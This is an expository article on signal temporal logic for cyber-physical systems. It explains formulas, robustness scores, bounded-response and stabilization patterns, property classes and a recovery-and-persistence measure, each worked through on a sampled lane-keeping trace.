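# Signal temporal logic for autonomous systems: specifying and monitoring recovery and persistence

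## Signals, formulas and the margin by which a formula holds

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as the speed of a car, the voltage at a point in a circuit or the distance between a drone and a wall. An STL formula combines inequalities on these quantities with operators for time. An engineer can use it to state a requirement like "if the car leaves its lane, it is back within six seconds and then stays in it" precisely enough for a program to check a recording of a drive against it. The check returns true or false, and can also return a number, called the robustness of the formula, whose size is the margin by which the formula holds or fails. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced the logic in 2004. It is mainly used for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as vehicles, aircraft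 and robots.

### Origins

The first users Maler and Ničković had in mind were circuit designers. Many chips combine digital parts, whose signals are true or false, with analog parts, whose voltages vary continuously. Designers of digital hardware had good tools for proving a design correct, while designers of mixed chips relied on simulation. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describe the practice: a few nanoseconds of circuit behaviour often took hours or days to simulate, and designers then went through the output with measuring commands and hand-written scripts that they often could not reuse. One of the requirements they wanted to automate concerns stabilization. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger switches on, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In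 STL this takes one line:

G ( |x| < 6 ∧ ( ↑trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1 ) )

Here G means "always", F means "eventually", and ↑trigger is true at the instant when the trigger switches on.

The operators G and F come from the study of computer programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove things about operating systems and other programs that run without end and so cannot be judged by a final output. With G and F he could state that a bad state never occurs, or that every request eventually gets an answer. He expressly set aside the question of how long the answer takes. Ron Koymans took it up in 1990 with metric temporal logic, which puts numerical time bounds on the operators, so that "eventually" can become "within 3 seconds". Alur, Feder and Henzinger (1996) explain in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* that once a formula over continuous time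 can require an event *exactly* 5 time units after another, no algorithm can decide in general whether any behaviour satisfies a given formula. Their metric interval temporal logic (MITL) restores decidability by ruling out intervals that consist of a single point. A formula can still require the second event between 4.9 and 5.1 time units after the first. All these logics use propositions that are either true or false at an instant. Maler and Ničković took a part of MITL with bounded intervals and replaced the propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals.

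### Signals, predicates and the lane trace

A signal, or trace, records one or more real-valued quantities over time. Mathematically, it is a function from instants to values. Simulators and sensors deliver values only at separate instants, so defining the signal between them requires a convention. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) holds each value constant until the next sample.

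The lane trace is a signal short enough that we can work out every definition on it by hand. Let d be how far a car is inside its lane boundary, in metres, sampled once per second from t = 0 to t = 12. A negative value means the car is over the line.

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
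| d ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The car drifts out of its lane for three samples, comes back, touches the line once more at t = 7 and then stays inside. Such departures are normal in driving. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) observe in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a car may occasionally have to violate lane keeping because of a disturbance, such as a neighbouring vehicle crowding it.

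A predicate is an inequality of the form μ(x) ≥ c on the signal's value at one instant, where μ is a function of the signal's components and c is a constant. For the lane trace, the predicate is d ≥ 0, denoted φ throughout. It fails at t = 2, 3, 4 and 7.

### Formulas and their meaning

Four constructions suffice to build every formula. With p for a predicate and ψ for any formula, the grammar in Chen and colleagues is

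ψ ::= p | ¬ψ | ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | ψ₁ U[a,b] ψ₂

that is, a predicate, "not", "and", and "until" with a time interval. The meaning of a formula at an instant t follows from the meaning of its parts:

- p holds at t if the inequality is true of the signal's value at t.
- ¬ψ holds at t if ψ does not hold at t.
- ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ holds at t if both parts do.
- ψ₁ U[a,b] ψ₂ holds at t if ψ₂ holds at some instant t′ between t + a and t + b, and ψ₁ holds at every instant from t up to, but not including, t′.

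The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F[a,b] ψ, stands for true U[a,b] ψ and means that ψ holds at some instant in the interval, whatever happens before. "Always", G[a,b] ψ, stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬ψ and means that ψ holds at every instant in the interval. "Or" and "implies" are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. A whole trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at t = 0.

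The interval is relative to the time of evaluation, so the same formula can be true at one time and false at another. On the lane trace, G[0,3] φ is true at t = 8, where it covers the samples from 8 to 11. At t = 5 it covers the samples from 5 to 8 and is false because φ is false at t = 7.

Papers treat the end points of "until" differently. For example, ¬φ U[0,3] φ means "out of the lane until back in it, within three seconds". The car is outside the lane at t = 2, 3 and 4 and back in it at t = 5, so the formula is true at t = 2 by the definition above. In its true-or-false semantics, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) requires the first condition to still hold at t′. Under that definition, no signal could satisfy the formula, since the car would have to be outside and inside the lane at the same instant. Maler and Ničković use a third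 version, the strict "until", which doesn't require the first condition to hold at either t or t′. Anyone who moves a formula from one tool to another has to check which version the new tool implements. The lane-trace examples follow Chen and colleagues.

Because "until", "eventually" and "always" refer to later instants, the truth of a formula at t depends on a stretch of signal after t. The horizon of the formula is the length of that stretch at its longest. To find it, one adds up the upper ends of the intervals along each nesting of operators and takes the largest sum. Chen and colleagues give the example

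(ψ₁ U[0,5] G[1,2] ψ₂) ∧ F[0,10] G[1,6] ψ₂

The first half needs at most 5 + 2 = 7 time units. In the second half, the "eventually" can reach as far as instant 10, and the "always" then covers another 6 time units, ending at 16. The whole formula therefore has horizon 16, and the lane trace, which ends at 12, is too short to guarantee a verdict. A verdict can also come well before the horizon. For example, the formula G[0,12] φ has horizon 12, but the lane trace already violates it at t = 2.

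### Monitoring one run and proving all of them

An online monitor is a program that reads a signal as it arrives and reports whether a formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. An offline monitor starts with the complete trace and can move back and forth in it.

The basic offline procedure evaluates a formula from the inside out. The formula F[0,9] G[0,3] φ means "at some point in the first nine seconds, a three-second stretch begins in which the car is in its lane". To check it, the program first computes the bottom row of the table above. From that row it computes whether G[0,3] φ is true at each instant from 0 to 9. G[0,3] φ is true only at t = 8 and t = 9, but F ("eventually") needs just one true entry, so the trace satisfies the formula.

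As Maler explains in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, verification has to show that the set of all behaviours a system can produce lies inside the set that the formula allows, whereas monitoring only has to check whether one given behaviour belongs to that second set. Monitoring therefore needs no mathematical model of the system. The trace may come from a simulator, a black box or a real car, and the system's complexity affects only how long traces take to produce and how many would be needed to cover its behaviour. Verification requires a faithful model, a formal line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for the computation. Maler thinks that very few systems with physical parts meet the first two of these conditions.

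Monitoring covers only the recorded drive. The lane trace shows that this car does not always stay in its lane, since one counterexample refutes a claim about all drives, but a trace without departures would have established nothing about the next drive. The undecidability that Alur, Feder and Henzinger had to avoid matters less here, because it concerns the search for some behaviour that satisfies a formula, and a monitor is given the behaviour. On a finite list of samples, it can check whether a required event occurs exactly 5 seconds later by looking at one entry.

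### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a car 1 centimetre over the line and a car 2 metres over it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give two signals that both satisfy the requirement "whenever the value falls below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One only just reaches the two thresholds, so a little noise is enough to make it fail. To distinguish such signals, they define the degree of robustness as the distance the signal would have to move, at its point of greatest displacement, before the formula changed its truth value.

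Computing that distance directly means searching through all possible signals. In practice one computes an estimate, ρ, by recursion on the formula. The rules replace true and false by numbers, "and" by the minimum and "or" by the maximum:

- for a predicate μ(x) ≥ c, ρ at t is μ(x(t)) − c;
- for ¬ψ, it is the ρ of ψ with the sign reversed;
- for ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂, it is the smaller of the two values, and for ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ the larger;
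- for G[a,b] ψ, it is the minimum of ρ(ψ) over the instants from t + a to t + b;
- for F[a,b] ψ, it is the maximum over the same instants;
- for ψ₁ U[a,b] ψ₂, each candidate t′ in the interval gets the minimum of ρ(ψ₂) at t′ and all values of ρ(ψ₁) from t up to t′, and ρ is the maximum over the candidates.

On the lane trace, the robustness of φ at each instant is d. The robustness of "always φ over [0,12]" is the minimum of the thirteen samples, −0.5, which occurs at t = 3. For F[0,9] G[0,3] φ, the minimum over the window [t, t+3] is 0.2 at t = 8, 0.4 at t = 9 and negative for every other t in [0,9], so the formula's robustness is the maximum of these, 0.4.

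The signal satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative, so a value of −0.5 proves that the car did not stay in its lane. A value of zero does not show whether the formula holds. When d is exactly 0, for example, φ is true and ¬φ is false, but both have robustness 0. Some authors count zero as satisfaction, which is correct for a single predicate of the form d ≥ 0 but wrong for its negation.

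The size of ρ also gives a guarantee, which Donzé and Maler restate from Fainekos and Pappas. If every quantity that the predicates compare with a threshold changes by less than the absolute value of ρ at every instant, the verdict stays the same. A position sensor error below 0.5 metres therefore cannot explain the violation in the lane trace. The guarantee also helps with the gaps between samples. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) shows a robot whose sampled positions all miss an obstacle although the path between two of them goes straight through it. Robustness can rule out such cases. From t = 8 onwards, the samples of the lane trace stay at least 0.2 metres inside the line. If the car's dynamics keep d less than 0.2 metres from the latest sample until the next one arrives, the car was inside the lane between those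 samples too.

The guarantee is conservative because the recursive rules can underestimate the true distance. The formula ¬φ U[0,3] φ from above shows this at t = 2. The best candidate for the return is t′ = 5, where ρ(φ) is 0.3, but the minimum also includes ρ(¬φ) at t = 4, which is 0.1, so the formula's robustness is 0.1. On a sampled signal, this formula is true in exactly the same cases as F[0,3] φ, because if the car is inside the lane at some sample in the interval, there is a first such sample, and the car is outside at every earlier sample in the interval. But the robustness of F[0,3] φ at t = 2 is 0.3. This larger value is the true distance here, since only a push of more than 0.3 metres at t = 5 would make either formula false. A low positive value may therefore come from how the formula is written rather than from fragile behaviour.

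When only part of the signal has arrived, the formula's margin generally has a range of possible values, which Deshmukh and colleagues call the robust satisfaction interval.

### One instant decides the value

The minimum and the maximum each depend on a single sample. In the lane trace, the value −0.5 comes from t = 3, and the other three violations don't affect it. A car that went 0.5 metres over the line for one second and otherwise stayed well inside would get the same −0.5 as a car that drove 0.5 metres over the line for all thirteen samples. A car 0.6 metres over for one second would rank below both. This is a serious limitation for recovery requirements, which concern how long a violation lasts, because the robustness of "always φ" does not measure duration.

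"Eventually" has the same defect in reverse. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive at some time within an interval. One is positive for much of the interval, one has a short positive spike, and one becomes positive only just before the deadline. All three reach the same maximum and so have the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the third one fail. They therefore add a separate measure, time robustness, for shifts along the time axis. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes the ordinary value as a "vertical margin" and gives the example of two cars that must reach 80 km/h within ten seconds, where one does so early and the other barely in time.

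Mehdipour and colleagues propose averaging margins over time. They scale all signals to the range from −1 to 1 and halve each predicate's margin. If "always" fails, its score is the average margin over the interval, with positive margins counted as zero. If it holds, they use a geometric mean, so that a single weak moment still lowers the score noticeably. If we treat d in metres as already scaled and let each sample last one second, "always φ" on the lane trace scores −0.9 / 12, halved, or about −0.04. The car that is 0.5 metres out the whole time scores −0.25. The two scores are now far apart, and the sign still shows as reliably as before whether the formula holds.

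An averaged score no longer guarantees that the formula survives any disturbance smaller than the score. Over the last four seconds of the lane trace (t = 8 to t = 12), the averaged score of "always φ" is about 0.22, but a push of 0.21 metres towards the line would put the car outside at t = 8. The ordinary robustness over the same stretch is 0.2, which is the exact limit. According to *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), most of the newer measures also lose the link between sign and verdict in exchange for easier computation or optimization. Ordinary robustness, together with a separate count of how long each violation lasted, is therefore better evidence about safety.

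### Different units in one number

Every value in the lane trace is in metres, but requirements on real vehicles usually mix quantities, and then the minimum compares values in different units, such as metres and kilometres per hour. Suppose a car must stay in its lane and below a speed limit, and its smallest margins over some stretch are 0.2 metres and 1 km/h. The robustness of the conjunction is 0.2, the lane margin. If the distance is recorded in centimetres instead, the margins for the same drive become 20 and 1, and the robustness is now 1, the speed margin. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that a robustness value formed from different units has no direct physical interpretation. Their own logic, which is more expressive than STL, inherits the problem from the standard STL definition.

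This problem is greatest in falsification, where a program varies the inputs to a simulated system and uses robustness to guide its search for a violation. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) considers an automatic transmission with one limit on speed and another on engine rotation. The two scales differ so much that the speed value usually hides the rotation value, so an ordinary search would be expected to look only for ways to break the speed limit, even if the rotation limit were easier to break.

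Rescaling helps if it is done separately for each predicate. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers a requirement that either the speed stays below 50 for ten seconds or the engine exceeds 2700 revolutions per minute at some time within thirty. In its example run, the speed never exceeds 5 and the engine never exceeds 1000. The margins are 45 and −1700, and the "or" takes the larger, 45. Dividing by 2100, the largest margin that either predicate can reach, gives about 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the run is close to violating the requirement. But the speed margin can be at most 50, and dividing by 50 gives 0.9, which better reflects how far the car's speed is below the limit.

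Chalupa and colleagues likewise recommend dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds before computing margins. As *Causality-Aided Falsification* points out, choosing the scales well takes expert knowledge of the system. The choice affects the size of a margin but not the verdict, because multiplying a margin by a positive constant never changes its sign.

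## Responding by a deadline and holding a condition

The requirement to return to the lane within six seconds and then stay there combines a response to an event with a condition that must last. STL has a standard pattern for each, and engineers often nest one inside the other.

### Bounded response

A bounded response requirement sets a fixed time within which an answer must follow an event. In STL it has the form

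G ( a → F[0,b] c )

where a is the trigger, c is the answer and b is the deadline, counted from every instant at which a is true. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, give the example of a temperature that must fall below 90 degrees within 5 minutes whenever it exceeds 100. They also monitored a simulated incubator, a heated box for growing tempeh, with a formula that gives the temperature 360 time units to return to its minimum. When they simulated the opening of the lid, the temperature stayed low for too long and the monitor reported a violation.

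For the lane trace, let the trigger be ¬φ (the car is outside its lane), the answer φ and the deadline three seconds:

G[0,9] ( ¬φ → F[0,3] φ )

The outer interval stops at 9 so that every deadline falls within the trace, which ends at 12. The car leaves its lane at t = 2 and is back at t = 5, exactly on the deadline. It leaves again at t = 7 and is back at t = 8. Both returns meet their deadlines, so the formula is true.

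To find the robustness, we rewrite a → c as ¬a ∨ c. At each t, the implication then takes the larger of two values: d at t, and the largest d from t to t + 3. The second range includes t itself, so only the second value matters:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest d from t to t + 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

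"Always" takes the smallest entry, 0.3, at t = 2. That value comes from the sample at t = 5, when a push of more than 0.3 metres would have made the car miss the deadline. With a deadline of two seconds, the formula is false and its robustness is −0.1.

In this example, the trigger is the negation of the response, so the formula can be simplified. If the car is inside the lane at t, F[0,3] φ is already true at t. The formula is therefore equivalent to G[0,9] F[0,3] φ, and both versions rule out four consecutive samples outside the lane.

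### Overlapping triggers

Each instant when the trigger is true sets its own deadline. In the lane trace, the samples at t = 2, 3 and 4 set deadlines at t = 5, 6 and 7, and the single return at t = 5 meets all of them. The pattern does not require a separate response for each trigger. This is harmless for lane keeping, but a delivery robot that receives three orders in a minute and then makes only one delivery within the hour also satisfies "every order is followed by a delivery within an hour".

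When a trigger lasts for some time, engineers often use only the instant it switches on, as Maler and Ničković did in their stabilization formula. This choice can change the verdict. Suppose an alarm sounds for ten seconds, the driver must brake within three seconds of the trigger, and the driver brakes once, briefly, two seconds after the alarm starts. If the trigger is the start of the alarm, the driver has complied. If the trigger is the alarm itself, every instant of the alarm sets its own three-second deadline, and the formula is false because the driver doesn't brake again after, for example, the third second.

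Switch-on triggers miss a condition that already holds when a recording starts. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) defines the rising edge of a condition to require an earlier instant, before the condition became true. If the car is already outside its lane when the recording starts, that departure has no rising edge and sets no deadline.

The response can also be a state or an event. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues give a satellite requirement from an industrial project. The pointing error must be below 2 degrees within 180 seconds of a command to the reaction wheels. When the error is already below 2 degrees as the command arrives, F[0,180] is true at once, even if the manoeuvre pushes the error above 2 degrees a second later and keeps it there for ten minutes. Boufaied and colleagues also define an event version, in which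 the response must be a new change after the trigger. This version rejects that case, but it also rejects a satellite whose error stays below 2 degrees throughout, because the error never crosses from above 2 degrees to below.

### Triggers that never fire

If the trigger never becomes true, the implication holds at every instant and so does the whole formula. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It can make an impossible requirement look like a success:

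G[0,9] ( d ≤ −1 → F[0,0] φ )

This formula requires a car that is at least 1 metre over the line to be inside its lane at the same instant. No car can do that, but the formula is true for the lane trace because d never falls to −1. Its robustness is the smallest value of d + 1, which is 0.5, the distance by which the car avoided the trigger. This is larger than the 0.3 for the response requirement, which the car actually met. Ranking requirements or test runs by robustness can therefore put an untested requirement ahead of a tested one.

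Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe a related failure that affects a whole specification. Two processes share a resource, and the specification forbids them to use it at the same time. A program in which neither process ever gets the resource satisfies this specification. The specification must also require that any process requesting the resource eventually gets it. A monitor can guard against such failures with little extra work by reporting how often each trigger fired. On the lane trace, the trigger ¬φ is true at four samples and the trigger d ≤ −1 at none.

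### Answers that do not last

The return at t = 5 satisfies the response formula even though the car is outside again two seconds later, because the new departure starts a new deadline. Sampled once per second, a car that alternated forever between three seconds outside its lane and one second inside would satisfy G(¬φ → F[0,3] φ) despite being outside 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the response pattern too weak to express resilience, by which they mean quick recovery followed by a long period without violations.

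### "Eventually always" and "always eventually"

Persistence means that a condition, once reached, keeps holding. Without time bounds, the formula is F G φ ("eventually always φ"), which means that φ holds forever from some instant on. Reversing the operators gives G F φ ("always eventually φ"), which means that after every instant there is a later one at which φ holds. Manna and Pnueli call this recurrence.

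If φ means that a car is in its lane, then a car that drifts out for one second every minute, forever, satisfies G F φ but violates F G φ. If it instead weaves for an hour and then stays in its lane forever, it satisfies both. Any behavior that satisfies F G φ also satisfies G F φ, because if φ holds forever from some point on, it holds again after every instant.

"Eventually always φ" and "always eventually φ" become equivalent on a finite trace if one evaluates them as though nothing came after it. Both are then true exactly when φ holds at the last sample, because "always" and "eventually" cover only that sample when evaluated there. A car that is outside its lane for twelve samples and inside at the thirteenth and last would satisfy both. Engineers therefore need formulas with explicit time bounds to check recordings.

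### Within α, hold for β

The bounded form of "eventually always" is

F[0,α] G[0,β) φ

The formula requires φ to hold throughout a stretch of length β that begins within time α. Chen and colleagues note that this form is often called stability or stabilization. The round bracket excludes the end point, so with one sample per second, G[0,3) covers three samples and G[0,3] covers four.

Take α = 6 and β = 3 and evaluate the formula at t = 2, when the car leaves its lane. The stretch may begin at any sample from t = 2 to t = 8. For each possible beginning, the robustness of G[0,3) φ is the smallest of three values of d:

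| stretch begins at | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest d over three samples | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The formula is true with robustness 0.2, but only because of the car's return at t = 8, the last permitted start time. The return at t = 5 fails because it lasts only two seconds. The car departs again between the two returns, but this does not affect the result. The recovery formula of Chen and colleagues differs because it accepts only the first return.

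The deadline the car can meet depends on how long it must then stay in its lane. At t = 2, the shortest sufficient α is three seconds for a hold of one or two seconds, and six seconds for a hold of three, four or five seconds. The trace ends too early to determine α for longer holds. A specification that sets a deadline for the return but leaves the hold vague therefore does not determine how quickly the car must recover.

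Usually the form stands behind a trigger, as in Maler and Ničković's circuit example. He and colleagues give another: when one signal reaches 0, a second must, within 100 time units, begin a stretch of at least 20 in which it stays at 0. For the lane trace, the corresponding formula is

G[0,7] ( ↑¬φ → F[0,6] G[0,3) φ )

The formula is true, and the stretch that begins at t = 8 meets its requirement for both departures, at t = 2 and t = 7. After that stretch, the formula requires nothing more of the car until the car leaves the lane again.

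### Settling time

Control engineers have long used a similar measure called the settling time, which is how long the output takes, after a sudden change in a system's target value, to enter a tolerance band around its final value and stay there. The band is often 2% or 5% of the change. The time until the output first reaches the target is a kind of rise time, and an upper limit on it is an ordinary bounded-response requirement. In the lane trace, the car first returns three seconds after t = 2 and settles six seconds after t = 2, at least within the recording. The settling time depends on the band. If we require d ≥ 0.3 instead of d ≥ 0, the sample of 0.2 at t = 8 no longer qualifies and the settling time is seven seconds.

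The requirement "the settling time is at most T" can be written as G[T,∞) φ, without an "eventually". This is equivalent to the "eventually always" formula F[0,T] G φ, because if φ holds forever from some instant no later than T, it also holds forever from T, and T is itself one of the instants that F[0,T] allows. Boufaied and colleagues made this simplification for a satellite whose documentation required the pointing error to stabilize below 2 degrees in under 2000 seconds. With an expert from the company, they rewrote the requirement as a limit of 2 degrees from 2000 seconds on.

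With a limited hold, the simplification is no longer valid. At t = 2, F[0,5] G[0,2) φ is true because the car is in its lane at t = 5 and t = 6. G[5,7) φ, which requires the hold to start at the deadline, covers t = 7 and t = 8 and is false. Requiring a system to hold a condition *from* a deadline is stricter than requiring it to begin a hold *by* that deadline.

### Chattering around the threshold

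A signal chatters when it crosses a threshold back and forth in quick succession. Suppose a second car drives along the lane boundary, with d = −0.1 at every even t and d = 0.1 at every odd t. If this goes on for ever, "always eventually φ" is true and "eventually always φ" is false. The bounded forms give these results:

| Formula | Lane trace | Chattering car |
|---|---|---|
| G[0,9] ( ¬φ → F[0,3] φ ) | true, 0.3 | true, 0.1 |
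| F[0,6] G[0,1) φ at t = 2 | true, 0.5 | true, 0.1 |
| F[0,6] G[0,3) φ at t = 2 | true, 0.2 | false, −0.1 |
| G[0,9] ( ¬φ → F[0,3] d ≥ 0.2 ) | true, 0.1 | false, −0.1 |

The response formula accepts the chattering car because the car never stays outside the lane for long. Requiring the car to stay inside for one second after it returns does not change the result, because one second covers only a single sample. Requiring three seconds makes the formula reject the car, even with a longer deadline, because the car is never inside the lane for three consecutive samples.

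The last row uses hysteresis instead, which means that the threshold for a successful return is set some distance from the threshold for a departure. The temperature requirement in *MSTLO* also uses hysteresis, with its trigger at 100 degrees and its response at 90. Hysteresis filters out only small oscillations. A car that swings between 0.3 metres inside and 0.3 metres outside would again satisfy the last formula, and only a hold would rule it out.

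Holds are sensitive to brief errors. The lane trace shows the car 0.1 metres over the line at t = 7. If the sensor was wrong for that one sample and the car was actually 0.1 metres inside, the three-second hold began at t = 5, and the car recovered in three seconds instead of the measured six.

### Classes of temporal properties

Manna and Pnueli wanted a checklist to help people notice missing requirements. They started from Leslie Lamport's division into safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. They kept the safety class and divided the rest more finely. They classified properties of infinite runs by the conditions each property places on a run's prefixes, or finite beginnings.

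| Class | Typical formula | Condition on the run |
|---|---|---|
| safety | G p | every prefix is acceptable |
| guarantee | F p | at least one prefix is acceptable |
| obligation | G p ∨ F q | a logical combination of safety and guarantee conditions |
| recurrence | G F p | infinitely many prefixes are acceptable |
| persistence | F G p | all prefixes are acceptable, with finitely many exceptions |
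| reactivity | G F p ∨ F G q | a logical combination of recurrence and persistence conditions |

Every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property, and the obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties.

Response without a deadline, G(a → F c), is a recurrence property. Manna and Pnueli show this by rewriting it as the equivalent statement that, at infinitely many instants, no occurrence of a still lacks a response c. If c must eventually hold forever after a occurs, as in G(a → F G c), the formula is a persistence property, because it is equivalent to "from some point on, if a has ever occurred, c is true".

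Deadlines move these formulas into lower classes. On a signal with regular samples, G(a → F[0,b] c) is a safety property. The bad event is a trigger that has gone unanswered for longer than b, and it shows up in a finite prefix. "Eventually always" changes class according to which operator carries the bound:

- F G φ, with no bounds, is a persistence property.
- F[0,α] G φ is a safety property, since it is equivalent to G[α,∞) φ.
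- F G[0,β) φ is a guarantee property, since one completed hold satisfies it for good.
- F[0,α] G[0,β) φ is both a safety and a guarantee property, since a fixed number of samples decides it. For α = 6 and β = 3, nine samples are enough.

Manna and Pnueli gave no name to the properties that are both safety and guarantee. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, labels them "bottom", and *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) uses the name "Finitary" for such formulas. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), they are exactly the properties that one can write using only the temporal operator "next" (X), which refers to the following sample. For example, F[0,1] G[0,2) φ becomes (φ ∧ Xφ) ∨ (Xφ ∧ XXφ). The class of a formula also affects whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict on it.

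### How common these patterns are

The satellite requirements come from LuxSpace, which builds small satellites, and describe the subsystem that controls the satellite's orientation. Boufaied and colleagues used them to test a taxonomy of requirements on signals. Two team members classified all 41 requirements, and an expert in the field checked the result.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
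| data assertion (a limit on a signal's value) | 7 | the pointing error is below 2° from 2000 s on |
| spike | 1 | the pointing error has a spike at most 20 s wide |
| oscillation | 1 | the pointing error oscillates with a period of at least 0.01 s |
| functional relationship (a limit on a quantity computed from signals) | 17 | measured and real angular velocity differ by at most a set tolerance |
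| order relationship (one event or state follows or precedes another) | 15 | the pointing error is below 2° within 180 s of a wheel command |

All 15 order relationships are responses. None is a precedence requirement, which would forbid an effect without an earlier cause. Six of the 15 set a deadline using "within", ranging from 60 seconds to 10,799 seconds (almost three hours), but none of these six specifies how long the response must last. Five other requirements in the list do require persistence, by limiting a signal from 2000 seconds onwards. They resemble limits on settling time, except that time is measured from the start of the run rather than from a disturbance.

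The list also includes a requirement that may be satisfied vacuously. It applies if the pointing error goes below 2 degrees after 16,200 seconds, but a second requirement keeps the error below 2 degrees from 2000 seconds on. If both apply to the same run and "goes below" means a crossing from above, a run that satisfies the second requirement can never trigger the first.

He and colleagues surveyed a wider range of sources. To train a program that translates English requirements into STL, they collected 130 formulas from scientific papers and industrial documents on driving, robotics, electronics and other fields:

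| Pattern | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| a condition always holds, or is eventually reached | 39 | 30.0% |
| immediate response, with no temporal operator after the trigger | 27 | 20.8% |
| response with a temporal operator | 33 | 25.4% |
| stabilization or recurrence | 31 | 23.8% |

Response patterns thus make up 60 of the 130 formulas, and 112 begin with "always". The last row combines "eventually always" with "always eventually", so it does not show how many formulas require a condition to last. One of its examples describes recurrence, requiring a robot to keep returning to each of two regions within two time units. He et al. do not regard their sample as statistically exhaustive. The sample also includes formulas from the satellite project, so the two sets of counts are not independent.

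Limits on how a signal moves to a new value are rarer in research papers. Boufaied and colleagues reviewed the example formulas in the literature on monitoring cyber-physical systems and made 64 entries, one for each combination of paper and logic. All 64 contain a data assertion, and 48 contain a relationship between signals. Only five contain a rise or fall time, and two contain a limit on overshoot, the amount by which a signal exceeds its target.

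## Recovery followed by persistence

The stabilization formula, F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, demands a lasting return to the lane but overlooks failed attempts before it. Chen and colleagues wanted a requirement about one particular recovery, the one that ends the current violation, together with a measure of how quick and how lasting that recovery was. Their formula is

R(α,β)(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

Recovery followed by persistence means that φ stays false until a stretch of length β begins, at most α from now, in which φ holds throughout. Time advances in whole steps, and β is at least 1.

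### Only the first return counts

"Until" requires ¬φ at every instant before the stretch begins, so the stretch can begin only at the first instant φ is true. If φ does not stay true for long enough from that instant, the formula is violated, even if φ later holds for long enough.

With α = 6 and β = 3, R is false on the lane trace at t = 2, when the car leaves its lane, because the first return, at t = 5, is too short. The stabilization formula is true at t = 2 because of the stretch inside the lane that begins at t = 8. That stretch doesn't satisfy R because R requires ¬φ to hold until the stretch begins, and the car was inside its lane at t = 5 and t = 6. R implies the stabilization formula with the same α and β, but the converse does not hold.

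Chen and colleagues chose the first return because they wanted to measure its recovery time and duration, and if several returns match a formula, it is unclear which one to measure. This choice makes R sensitive to sensor errors during a violation. For example, a faulty reading might show the car inside its lane at t = 3, in the middle of its first departure, before the car returns permanently at t = 5. If the faulty reading lasts one second, it counts as a first return of that length, so R is false for every β above 1, although the stabilization formula is still true.

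If φ already holds at the moment of evaluation, no recovery is needed, and R reduces to G[0,β) φ. If β = 1, the stretch is a single sample, and R reduces to F[0,α] φ, an ordinary deadline. If α = 0 as well, R(0,1)(φ) is just φ. Chen and colleagues point out that their language therefore expresses exactly what STL does, but they add a new way to score a formula.

### Two measured times

The score rests on two quantities. The recovery time at t is how long it takes from t until φ is true, and it is 0 if φ is true already. The durability is how long φ then stays true before it next fails. If the recovery or the next failure doesn't occur before the recording ends, the remaining length of the recording takes the place of the missing value. The score of R(α,β)(φ) is the pair

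(α − recovery time, durability − β)

The first number is how far ahead of the deadline the recovery came, and the second is how far the hold exceeded its minimum. For α = 6 and β = 3, the lane trace gives:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recovery time | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| durability | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| pair | (6,−1) | (6,−2) | (3,−1) | (4,−1) | (5,−1) | (6,−1) | (6,−2) | (5,1) | (6,1) |

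Measured from t = 2, recovery takes three seconds and lasts two. The pair (3,−1) means that the car came back three seconds early and left again one second too soon. The departure at t = 7 gets (5,1), but its durability is 4 only because the recording ends at t = 12. Within an episode, the recovery time decreases from one sample to the next while the durability stays the same, so the first sample is the strictest test.

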